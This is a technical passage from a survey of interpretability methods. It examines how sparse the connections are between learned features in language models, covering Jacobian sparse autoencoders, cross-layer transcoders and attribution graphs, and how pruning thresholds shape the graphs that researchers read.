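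A failure rate of 2.3 per cent amounts to about 24 of the 1,024 pairs on each token. If a Jacobian has only a few dozen large slopes, those 24 pairs would add substantially to its list of connections. The linearity also depends partly on the dictionary, because the share of linear functions was noticeably higher for Jacobian SAEs than for ordinary ones.

A function can be linear in each feature separately without being linear overall. The product of two activations, for example, is linear in each one when the other is fixed, but its slope in one equals the value of the other. So these tests don't show that a pair's slope is the same on every input, or that many small slopes add up correctly when many features change together.

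For pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410m, slopes varied from one input to the next, but usually by less than their own size. The median standard deviation of a slope across tokens was about 0.00026, compared with a median size of 0.0007. This is a rough estimate, because the median pair was active together only six times in the sample. Farnik and colleagues did not report a test that removed all the weak connections together.

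### Trained and random weights

Sparse connections may reflect the SAEs more than the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the scores for interpretability and reconstruction were similar to those for trained models. The similar interpretability scores of Jacobian and ordinary SAEs are therefore weak evidence that either has found what the model uses.

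Farnik and colleagues ran the same control for connections. They replaced the model's weights with random ones and trained both kinds of SAE again. With either kind, the trained model had a larger proportion of near-zero slopes than the random one. The difference was fairly small for ordinary SAEs but much larger for Jacobian SAEs, because the penalty removed more of the large slopes in the trained model than in the random one.

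Changing the dictionary greatly reduced the density of connections through the MLP, so the density doesn't come from the model alone. Ordinary SAEs make these connections look much denser than they need to be. But the penalty worked less well on random weights, which suggests that the dictionary isn't solely responsible either. Something the model learned in training seems to make sparse connections possible, and ordinary SAEs capture only a little of it.

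This conclusion depends on a fair comparison of trained and random weights, and shrinkage could make it unfair. In the comments on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the LessWrong post that announced the work, a reader asked what would happen if training merely multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant. Every slope would shrink and fewer would exceed the cutoff, but the connections would be no sparser. The comparison of norms doesn't settle this, because it shows the effect of the penalty, not of training the language model. The post's author agreed that the comparison with random weights needed more statistics, but did not consider the comparison a central claim.

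The reader added that correcting for overall scale would not be enough, because stretching the model's activity along a single output direction would enlarge only the slopes into that direction's feature. Measuring each connection as a share of the feature's total input would avoid this particular problem. Until someone compares trained and random weights this way, the evidence that training makes connections sparser is suggestive but incomplete.

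### A test by pruning

A more direct test of a sparse set of connections is to delete the weak ones and see how the model's predictions change. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) did this with Jacobian SAEs on a toy transformer of 216,000 parameters they had trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Each SAE had 512 features, so each pair of SAEs had 262,144 possible connections.

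They ranked the connections by integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the slope as the input features rise together from zero to their actual values, and kept only the strongest $n$. For each output feature, they zeroed the input features that had no remaining connection to it, ran the MLP, and recorded that output feature. They then decoded all the recorded features, let the model finish its prediction, and measured how far its probabilities had moved from the original model's. They repeated this for many values of $n$. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a low score means that predictions stay accurate with few connections.

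Jacobian SAEs were 8.5 per cent better than ordinary TopK SAEs when the scores of all four layers were added together. They were better in only two of the layers, even though Fillingham and colleagues tried 12 strengths of the penalty and used the best one for each layer. The first column of results below gives the change in this score. The second gives the change at the same penalties when the score is measured against the model running on both SAEs unpruned, which removes most of the effect of poor reconstruction. Negative numbers are improvements.

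| MLP layer | Compared with the original model | Compared with the unpruned SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +602% | +4% |
| 1 | −25% | −48% |
| 2 | −10% | −31% |
| 3 | +14% | +74% |

The large figure for layer 0 is less dramatic than it looks, because the scores there were tiny and the uncertainty was more than half the figure. In layers 1 and 2, the penalty did make the connections easier to prune, but poorer reconstruction offset part of the gain. This trade-off was clearer with stronger penalties. With the strongest, the layer 2 score measured against the unpruned SAEs fell by about 90 per cent, but the score measured against the original model was more than two and a half times as high as for ordinary SAEs.

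In layer 3, every penalty strength tested made both scores worse. Fillingham and colleagues suggest that they may have missed the right strength or that some layers are harder to make sparse in this way. A four-layer model trained on Shakespeare is very different from Pythia-410m, so the results don't overturn the earlier ones, but they show that a lower average slope doesn't guarantee that a layer needs fewer connections.

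Fillingham and colleagues also tried changing the dictionaries without adding a penalty. In their Staircase SAEs, each layer's dictionary contains the features of all earlier layers plus some new ones, so a property that passes through unchanged can keep the same feature. Across whole transformer blocks, including attention, these SAEs scored 63 per cent better than ordinary ones when the score was divided by the number of possible connections, and 29 per cent worse when it was not.

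The difference comes from dividing by the number of possible feature pairs, which in the last block is 20 times as large for the larger dictionaries. The undivided score was about 2.3 times as high as for ordinary SAEs, and dividing by 20 turned this into an improvement of 89 per cent. But TopK keeps the number of active features the same, so most of the extra pairs are inactive on any given token. The undivided score is more relevant to someone who has to read the connections, and by that measure Staircase SAEs helped only in the first block.

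### Beyond one small MLP

Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP at a time, and the models in these experiments have at most about 410 million parameters. Their MLPs also follow an older design. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two different readings of the input:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\big(\varphi(Gx) \odot Ux\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and $G$ and $U$ are weight matrices. The slopes are still easy to calculate, since the product rule adds just one more term:

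$$W_2\Big[\text{diag}\big(\varphi'(Gx)\odot Ux\big)\,G + \text{diag}\big(\varphi(Gx)\big)\,U\Big]$$

It is less clear that they would be sparse or stay the same between inputs, because each neuron now contains a product whose slopes depend on the other features present. A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* pointed to evidence that transcoders work less well on gated models and suspected that Jacobian SAEs might have the same problem.

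*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) builds sparse relations between features in another way, by applying a penalty inside the MLP. Its dictionaries are crosscoders, whose features each describe several layers. For each neuron and input, the penalty adds up every feature's contribution except the largest, which encourages each neuron to respond mainly to one feature at a time. This targets the nonlinearity more directly than a penalty on slopes, because a neuron with only one sizeable input can't mix features.

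*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) is closer to the early experiment with a linear map, except that the features are trainable too. At each layer, a transcoder learns to predict the features of the next layer. After an initial round of training, a later round uses fewer active features. It works backwards from the output and freezes each layer once it is finished. According to the paper, a feature lost in this process may still matter to the output.

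Attention is the larger obstacle, because its slopes must be computed for pairs of tokens as well as pairs of features. Fillingham and colleagues estimate that the full Jacobian of one attention layer in GPT-2 Small, an older model with 124 million parameters, would take up 2.25 terabytes for a text of 1,024 tokens. Even including the model's rescaling of the residual stream required too much computation for their training runs, so they replaced the rescaling with a simpler function that acts on each coordinate separately.

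Restricting the calculation to active features helps much less for an attention layer than for an MLP. With 32 active features per token, a text of 1,024 tokens has 32,768 active features on each side of the attention layer. Since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, about half of the roughly one billion input-output pairs could have a nonzero slope. That averages about half a million pairs per token, compared with 1,024 for the MLP.

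## The unpruned attribution graph of a single prompt

An attribution graph covers all of a model's layers at once, including attention, but only for one prompt. To introduce the method, Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an organisation they made up. The model completed the acronym with "DAG)". In a simplified diagram of how it did this, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for writing each word's first letter in the right position. The letter features then promote a "say DAG" feature and the output token itself.

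The researchers drew this diagram after pruning the graph and grouping similar features by hand. The raw graph has a node for every feature active on any token of the prompt, and an edge between nearly every pair of nodes that can affect one another.

### A linear copy of the model

Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model by swapping every MLP for the CLT's reconstruction of its output. With their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model (10 million features), the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, which made it fairly hard. But errors can also build up, because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

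To make a graph, they correct the replacement for one prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. At each token and layer, they subtract the CLT's reconstruction from the MLP's true output. The difference is the error.
3. They run the replacement with the recorded patterns and factors, adding the errors back as constants.

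The result, called the local replacement model, matches all of the original model's activations and outputs on that prompt. The match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the error corrections force it. Even a dictionary with no active features would match, since the corrections would supply everything. The largest dictionaries had normalised reconstruction errors of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

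Fixing attention helps make the connections between features linear, but it also removes part of the explanation. In the graph for the DAG prompt, "National" has little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which is fixed in the graph.

### What one edge adds up

Suppose that feature $s$ is active at token $c_s$ and layer $\ell_s$, and feature $t$ at token $c_t$ and layer $\ell_t$. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

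$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

The sum runs over the layers $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J$ connects the residual stream at the source's token to the residual stream at the target's token, with the MLPs blocked and attention fixed.

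$J$ is itself a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either continues along the residual stream, which changes nothing, or goes through one attention head. A head multiplies the vector by its attention weight $\alpha$ between the two tokens and by a fixed matrix, $OV$, that determines what it copies:

$$J = \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_i \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = I \;\text{ or }\; \alpha^{h_i}_{c_i \to c_{i+1}}\, OV_{h_i}$$

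If both features are on the same token, the path that uses no attention contributes the source's activation times the virtual weight. All other paths go through at least one head, and there can be many of them. Suppose ten attention layers with eight heads each lie between two features on neighbouring tokens. Eighty paths use exactly one head. Another 5,760 use two, because there are 45 pairs of layers, 64 combinations of heads, and two tokens where the path can be between the heads. The edge between the features is the sum of the contributions from all these paths and the longer ones. Standard attention gives every earlier token some weight, so the sum is rarely exactly zero.

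The preactivation of $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s \in S_t} A_{s \to t}$$

$S_t$ contains the features, token embeddings and errors that come before $t$. Ameisen and colleagues print this formula with $w_{s \to t}$ in place of $A_{s \to t}$, but they describe a sum of incoming edges, so the sum must include the activations. Embeddings and errors have no separate activation, so their edges equal their weights.

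*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) is an open-source library for building these graphs. One backward pass through the linear model, starting from a target feature, gives all of that feature's incoming edges. The number of passes therefore grows in proportion to the number of nodes, while the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

### How a hundred features produce a million edges

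A prompt of 10 tokens with 100 active features each has 1,000 feature nodes and 499,500 pairs of them. Not every pair can have an edge. The source must be in an earlier layer than the target, and its token must be the same or an earlier one. If $T$ tokens have $n$ active features each, in equal numbers across $L$ layers, the number of possible edges is

$$\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \times n^2\,\frac{L-1}{2L}$$

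The first factor counts pairs of tokens in which the source comes before the target or is the same token. The second counts pairs of features in which the source is in an earlier layer than the target. The dictionary for the 18-layer model has 17 layers because the model's first layer has no MLP. A ten-token prompt has 55 × 4,706, or about 259,000, edges. Error nodes, one for each token and layer, and token embeddings add about 50,000 more.

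Ameisen and colleagues report an L0 of 88 for their largest 18-layer dictionary and 235 for their largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, which has 30 million features. The table shows the formula's results for both, counting only edges between features. Both calculations use 17 layers, but using more would raise the Haiku figures by at most 6 per cent.

| Tokens | Edges with 88 features per token | Edges with 235 features per token |
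|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | 1.4 million |
| 20 | 770,000 | 5.5 million |
| 50 | 4.6 million | 33 million |
| 100 | 18 million | 131 million |

These estimates fit the researchers' statement that even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The acronym prompt, with about eight tokens, would have some 700 feature nodes and 130,000 edges in the 18-layer model. Doubling either the number of tokens or the active features per token roughly quadruples the number of edges. Doubling the number of layers also roughly quadruples it if each new layer has its own active features, but adds very few edges if the total number of active features stays the same.

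The full graph quickly becomes impractical as prompts get longer. A full table of edges for 100,000 nodes would have 10 billion entries and take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Hanna and colleagues therefore let users limit the number of nodes whose inputs the library computes. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and work backwards, computing inputs for the most influential features first.

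The formula counts connections of any size, so it doesn't show how many matter. Ameisen and colleagues find that a small part of the graph usually accounts for most of the significant paths, which is why they prune it. But even the raw graph leaves out how attention scores are computed. Each score depends on pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to, so explaining one head's score for one pair of tokens could take up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 terms. The graph also omits inactive features, even though active features can affect the answer by suppressing others.

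### Shorter paths between the same kinds of nodes

Changing the units can greatly change the number of nodes. In the DAG prompt, three features are active on "Digital", each for the word in different cases or contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later features. Only the word's first letter matters here, and if one feature replaced all three, it would need a third as many outgoing edges.

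A CLT also removes the copies of a feature that appear when each layer has its own transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features with per-layer transcoders. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1 that write directly to later layers.

One way to compare graphs is by the average length of the paths from the input tokens to the output, giving stronger paths more weight. Each edge's share is its absolute value divided by the total for all edges into the same node, and a path's strength is the product of its edges' shares. If 60 per cent of the influence went straight to the output and 40 per cent passed through one feature, the average length would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The measured average was 2.3 for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features and 3.7 for per-layer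 transcoders with the same total number of features.

Merging copies of a feature shortens paths, but each remaining feature can still have many connections. Suppose that seven copies of a feature connect to one another and to 100 later features, with 21 edges among the copies and 700 to the later features. Merging the copies makes the graph much smaller, but the merged node still has edges to all 100 later features. Similarly, a later feature with inputs from 100 different properties still has 100 inputs. Merging reduces the number of edges by removing nodes, without making the remaining nodes any less likely to be connected.

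The reduction in nodes can still be large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined a per-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 4B that had an L0 of 47 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. If all 34 layers were similar, each token would have about 1,600 active features, and ten tokens would have about 68 million edges. A CLT for Gemma 2 2B had an L0 of 9 at the corresponding layer. The same assumption over its 26 layers gives 234 features per token and about 1.4 million edges for ten tokens. The models and the quality of the dictionaries differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much a CLT shrinks the graph, but it does show why an L0 for one layer can't be compared directly with an L0 for the whole model.

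Merging copies also makes the graph less faithful to the model's own steps. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then reinforced one another through later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this. Its Copenhagen feature fixes its contributions to all later layers when it activates in layer 1, so nothing in between can change them. If the original model has the same back-and-forth between city and country, the CLT has replaced it with a different mechanism. In a per-layer graph, however, one missing feature can break a chain and hide where it began.

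### Neurons in place of trained features

A more basic option is to use the model's own neurons as units. Ameisen and colleagues tried this by setting neurons below a threshold to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder outperformed the neurons on every measure they used. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison with a different way of selecting neurons.

Neurons in a gated MLP can have positive or negative activations. Treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features, keeping the $k$ largest on each token, and setting the rest to zero turns the MLP into a sparse dictionary with almost no training. At first, this dictionary changed the model's predictions more than transcoders did. With a linear map trained to correct its output, it preserved the predictions better than transcoders, although it still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.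 Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

They also found that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. A "neuron feature", in their terms, has an encoder and a decoder that both point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron. The share depends on where one counts and on the cosine similarity required:

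| Features counted | Minimum similarity | Share matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Active features, later half of the layers | 0.7 | 14–59% |
| Nodes in attribution graphs, last third of the layers | 0.6 | 38–77% |
| Nodes in attribution graphs, first third of the layers | 0.6 | 10–33% |

The first row covers 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and the share was above half in seven of them. The other rows cover up to 200 graphs for each of nine transcoders, keeping only the 10, 25 or 100 most influential features per token. Neuron features are a much smaller part of the dictionaries themselves, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features.

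This suggests that switching from transcoders to neurons would leave many late-layer nodes nearly unchanged. The connections between those nodes would then come largely from the model's own weights, so another dictionary might not make them much sparser. The evidence is weaker for early layers, where fewer features match neurons.

The remaining features are less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random start. Features with a close match in the other run accounted for 30 per cent of activations in dictionaries of 32,000 features, but only 14 per cent in dictionaries of a million. Two such runs could give graphs of about the same size with mostly different nodes. JumpReLU transcoders were a partial exception, because many of their features recurred between runs without matching neurons.

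Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence on CLTs is more tentative. In two open CLTs, features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not reflect the model's computation. But a feature that accurately merged copies from several layers would also write to later layers, and it need not resemble any one neuron in the first of those layers.

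Shabalin and Piotrowski compare graphs by how much of the influence on the output comes from features rather than errors, not by the number of edges. With 10 to 100 active features per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better on this measure than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. So the best transcoders can explain more with the same number of nodes, possibly because a transcoder feature can combine several neurons into one node.

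Merging neurons into transcoder features doesn't always reduce the number of nodes. In one example, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", and three neurons with mixed meanings were active in layer 22. One responded to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features specific to "red", two of which were approximately weighted sums of four neurons. These features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but the pruned graph still contained three features for "red" in that layer.

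## How much must be pruned before a graph can be read

Nobody can read a graph with hundreds of thousands of edges, so researchers delete most of it before they look for an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues first remove the nodes that have little influence on the output, then the weakest edges between the remaining nodes. The size of the pruned graph depends on how they measure influence and how much of it they keep.

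### Influence through all paths

A feature can matter without having a strong edge to the output. In the acronym prompt, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through later features that promote the letter A and the combination "DA". Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output, using the same edge shares as for the average path length:

$$\bar{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

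Since a path's strength is the product of its shares, the entries of $\bar{A}^2$ add up all paths with two edges, those of $\bar{A}^3$ all paths with three, and so on, which gives the influence matrix:

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I$$

The series has finitely many nonzero terms because every edge leads to a later layer. A node's influence is its entry in the row of $B$ for the output token. If the graph has several output tokens, the node's influence is the average of its entries in those tokens' rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

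In a small invented graph, the output receives 6 from feature F, −3 from feature G and 1 from a token embedding E. F receives 4 from E and −1 from an error node R. G receives 1 from E and 1 from R.

| Node | Strengths of its paths to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.73 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| G | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.27 |

E has the weakest direct edge to the output but the most influence. The four influence values add up to 1.9, because a path from E through F counts towards both nodes. Keeping 80 per cent of the influence therefore means keeping 80 per cent of 1.9, not 80 per cent of the output's input.

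On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports the ranking of single features but doesn't show what happens when many low-ranked features are removed together, as in pruning.

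### Nodes first, then edges

The first step sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for about 80 per cent of the total. In the small graph, E and F have 70 per cent, and adding G would make it 86 per cent. The published pseudocode stops before it passes the threshold, so it would remove G. Some other implementations keep the node that crosses the threshold, but this makes little difference in a graph with thousands of nodes.

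Removing G also shows an effect of ignoring signs. The output's direct inputs added up to 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. Without G's −3, they add up to 7, so a reader of the pruned graph would not see that G lowered the output.

The second step recalculates the shares and influences using only the surviving nodes. It gives each edge a score:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = \bar{A}_{ts} \times \text{influence of } t$$

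For this step, an output token's influence is its probability. An edge into a node that barely affects the output gets a low score, even if it is that node's main input. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98 per cent of the total score. The shares into each node add up to 1 again after the first step, so this total covers only the edges that the first step left.

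With these settings, the number of nodes typically falls by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Most of the drop in edges follows from the drop in nodes. A tenth of the nodes form only about a hundredth of the pairs, so removing nodes alone would cut the edges by a factor of about 100. The edge step then needs to remove only four in five of the remaining edges. This estimate assumes that the surviving nodes were about as densely connected as the others.

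A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, for example, averages 67 inputs per node. Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to study.

### How much of the computation remains

Two scores measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from nodes that a person could interpret. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives short definitions of both. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes according to their influence. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that starts at an embedding and passes only through features. If $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$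 and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from errors, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}, \qquad \text{replacement} = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{embeddings}} B_{\text{out},\,s}$$

The sums for completeness cover the nodes that have inputs. In the small graph, these are F, G and the output. We can set the output's influence to 1. Completeness is then (1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5)/1.9, or 0.86. Replacement is the influence of E, which is 0.73.

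Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph by treating the removed nodes as errors. Removing G from the small graph lowers its completeness to 0.74 and its replacement score to 0.58. A node whose inputs are mostly known still counts partially toward completeness, but a path that contains even one error does not count toward the replacement score.

This makes replacement more sensitive to path length. For one example prompt, the unpruned graph from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. A rough calculation gives similar replacement scores. If 80 per cent of the input at each step avoids errors and a path has 2.3 steps, the CLT's average, then $0.8^{2.3}$, or 60 per cent, of paths avoid errors. For the per-layer transcoders, which average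 3.7 steps with 78 per cent avoiding errors at each, the figure is $0.78^{3.7}$, or 40 per cent.

Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the graph for another acronym prompt, each with a different pruning threshold for nodes:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes give a completeness of 0.58. The next 28 add 0.12, the next 82 add 0.13, and the last 99 add 0.04. On average, each of the last 99 nodes adds about a tenth as much as each of those 28. The graph with 236 nodes is more than four times as large as the one with 55, and it still leaves 13 per cent of the weighted input unexplained. Some of that gap would remain without any pruning, because the dictionary doesn't reproduce everything.

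### A feature with a thousand inputs

A made-up feature T shows how much the choice of pruning rule can matter. T has 10 strong inputs with an absolute size of 1.0 and 990 weak ones of about 0.02, which differ just enough to be ranked. The absolute sizes add up to 10 + 19.8 = 29.8, so the strong inputs hold 34 per cent of the total. A rule that keeps 80 per cent of the total absolute size has to keep all ten strong inputs and 692 weak ones.

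| Rule applied to T's inputs | Inputs kept | Share of absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the absolute total | 702 | 80% |
| 98% of the absolute total | 971 | 98% |
| Fixed cut-off of 0.1 | 10 | 34% |
| Fixed cut-off of 0.01 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Top 10 | 10 | 34% |
| Top 100 | 100 | 40% |

Together, the weak inputs may contribute very little. If their signs are random, their sum has a typical size of $0.02 \times \sqrt{990}$, or about 0.6. The strong inputs add up to 10 if they all have the same sign. In that case, the first rule keeps 692 of the weak edges, although the net effect of all 990 is only about 6 per cent of that of the ten strong inputs.

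But if all the weak inputs are positive as well, they add up to 19.8, twice as much as the strong ones. A cut-off of 0.1 would then remove two-thirds of T's input. All the rules in the table give the same results in both cases, because they don't use the signs.

A rule based on a share of the total also depends on how many weak inputs there are. With 125 or fewer, the ten strong inputs would make up at least 80 per cent of the total, and the first rule would keep only those. Adding weak inputs can turn a feature with ten listed connections into one with hundreds, even if the strong ones stay the same. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 avoids this, but someone has to know in advance where the tail begins. With a top-k rule, the reader decides how many connections to see. The top 100 would include 90 weak inputs barely different from the 900 left out.

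Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. If the ten strong inputs are positive and half the weak ones are negative, the total falls to 19.9, and 306 inputs reach 80 per cent of it. The list is shorter because it leaves out every input that suppresses T.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) first removes edges whose attributions fall below a threshold, then tests the remaining edges together by training a mask that switches them on or off. The mask is trained to change the output as little as possible while keeping a required share of the edges off. The paper notes that the threshold has to balance sparsity against keeping components that work together but have weak attributions. The mask is useful only if the first cut leaves such components in. The paper's example is a group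 of attention heads that help a model complete a sentence about two people with the right name.

### Cut-offs on the effect on the output

A slightly older method used fixed cut-offs, and applied them to averages over many sentences instead of to a single prompt. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. They used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the difference $m$ between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. For each SAE feature, they estimated how much $m$ would change if the feature's activation $a$ took its value from the other input:

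$$\widehat{IE} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

They used integrated gradients with ten points between the two activations to make the estimate more accurate. They kept every node whose average effect was above one cut-off and every edge whose effect was above another.

They then tested each circuit by setting all nodes outside it to their average values. Its faithfulness is

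$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to recover half of it. The conference version, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), added Gemma 2 2B, where the corresponding numbers were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons.

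This comparison favours the features because the circuits also contain SAE error nodes, each of which carries a whole vector instead of a single number. Marks and colleagues point this out and show results without the error nodes. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance fell severely. They also excluded roughly the first third of the model's layers from the test, because early features respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different ones.

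The circuits small enough to label by hand recovered much less of the models' performance, only about a fifth. In the 2024 version, a node cut-off of 0.1 left 69 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.19. In the later version, a cut-off adjusted to keep the labelling manageable left 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma 2 2B, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. These circuits cover only sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, whereas the earlier figures are averages over four types of sentence.

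### Shares by layer, by target and by stream

A single cut-off can fail when edges in different parts of a model have different scales. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built graphs to explain why a model prefers a wrong token to a correct one. Each node is the model's whole hidden state at one token and layer, not a dictionary feature. Their software can apply either one cut-off to all edges or a rule that keeps a set share of the total absolute edge weight between each pair of layers.

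Suppose the edges between two early layers are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and those between two later layers are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A fixed threshold of 0.2 keeps two of the later edges and none of the early ones. Keeping the largest edges that make up 90 per cent of the total for each pair of layers keeps two edges in both places. Tan and colleagues then discard every node that no longer has a path to the final prediction, so with a fixed threshold, one layer with small edges could disconnect everything before it.

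*SCAN* (2026) applies the threshold to each target separately. It ranks all the nodes that have a path to a target by their total influence on it, and keeps the highest-ranked ones up to a set share of that influence. If T's thousand inputs were its only sources, it would keep 702 of them at a threshold of 80 per cent, regardless of the rest of the graph.

Ranking all edges together gives a different result. Suppose another feature has the same influence on the output as T but only ten inputs, all equal. An 80 per cent threshold applied to the two features together keeps all ten of the other feature's inputs and 404 of T's. Ameisen and colleagues rank edges across the whole graph this way, but with a 98 per cent threshold.

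In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted the two-step method to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images from text by removing noise in several steps. The layers they studied process image and text in separate streams connected by attention. They applied the 80 and 98 per cent thresholds to each stream separately, because a single ranking could remove whole regions of one stream that take part in the computation. They never pruned error nodes.

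Each of these graphs explains the activation of one feature, not the finished image. The procedure works backwards from that feature, computes the inputs of at most 1,000 nodes, and drops contributions smaller than 0.001. It then merges nodes that represent the same feature at different positions. The table gives median sizes for 51 graphs of image features and 35 graphs of text features.

| Stage | Image: nodes | Image: edges | Text: nodes | Text: edges |
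|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 10,356 | 1.44 million | 4,092 | 1.30 million |
| Positions merged | 900 | 273,000 | 1,010 | 422,000 |
| Pruned | 310 | 16,300 | 493 | 61,200 |

The text graphs are smaller than the image graphs before pruning but larger after it. Mazur and colleagues explain that a few nodes hold much of the influence in the image stream, while influence in the text stream is spread more evenly, so it takes more nodes to reach 80 per cent. The example of T shows the same effect.

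The pruned graphs are still dense. The image graphs have a median of 310 nodes and 16,300 edges after pruning. Since 310 nodes form about 47,900 pairs, roughly a third of the pairs have an edge. In the text graphs, about half do. Before pruning, the shares were about two-thirds in the image graphs and five-sixths in the text graphs. These shares are approximate because they combine separate medians, and they understate the density because many pairs could never have an edge. Pruning makes the graphs much smaller, but each remaining node has an average of about 50 inputs in the image graphs and more than 120 in the text graphs.

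To check how much net input the pruned graphs had lost, Mazur and colleagues also compared the signed sum of the edges into the feature being explained with its actual preactivation, leaving out constant terms. Pruning raised the average difference from 7.9 to 12.4 per cent for image features and from 5.1 to 9.1 per cent for text features. Removing most of the edges therefore changed the total only slightly.

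In the image graphs, error nodes left a bigger gap than pruning did. They supplied about 30 per cent of the net input and features supplied 46 per cent, while pruning removed about 4 per cent. In the text graphs, features supplied 84 per cent and errors less than 4 per cent. The check covers only edges into the final feature, so pruning may have removed more of the input to other nodes. It could also have removed large positive and negative contributions that mostly cancelled out, leaving a small net change.

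### Why thresholds are hard to compare

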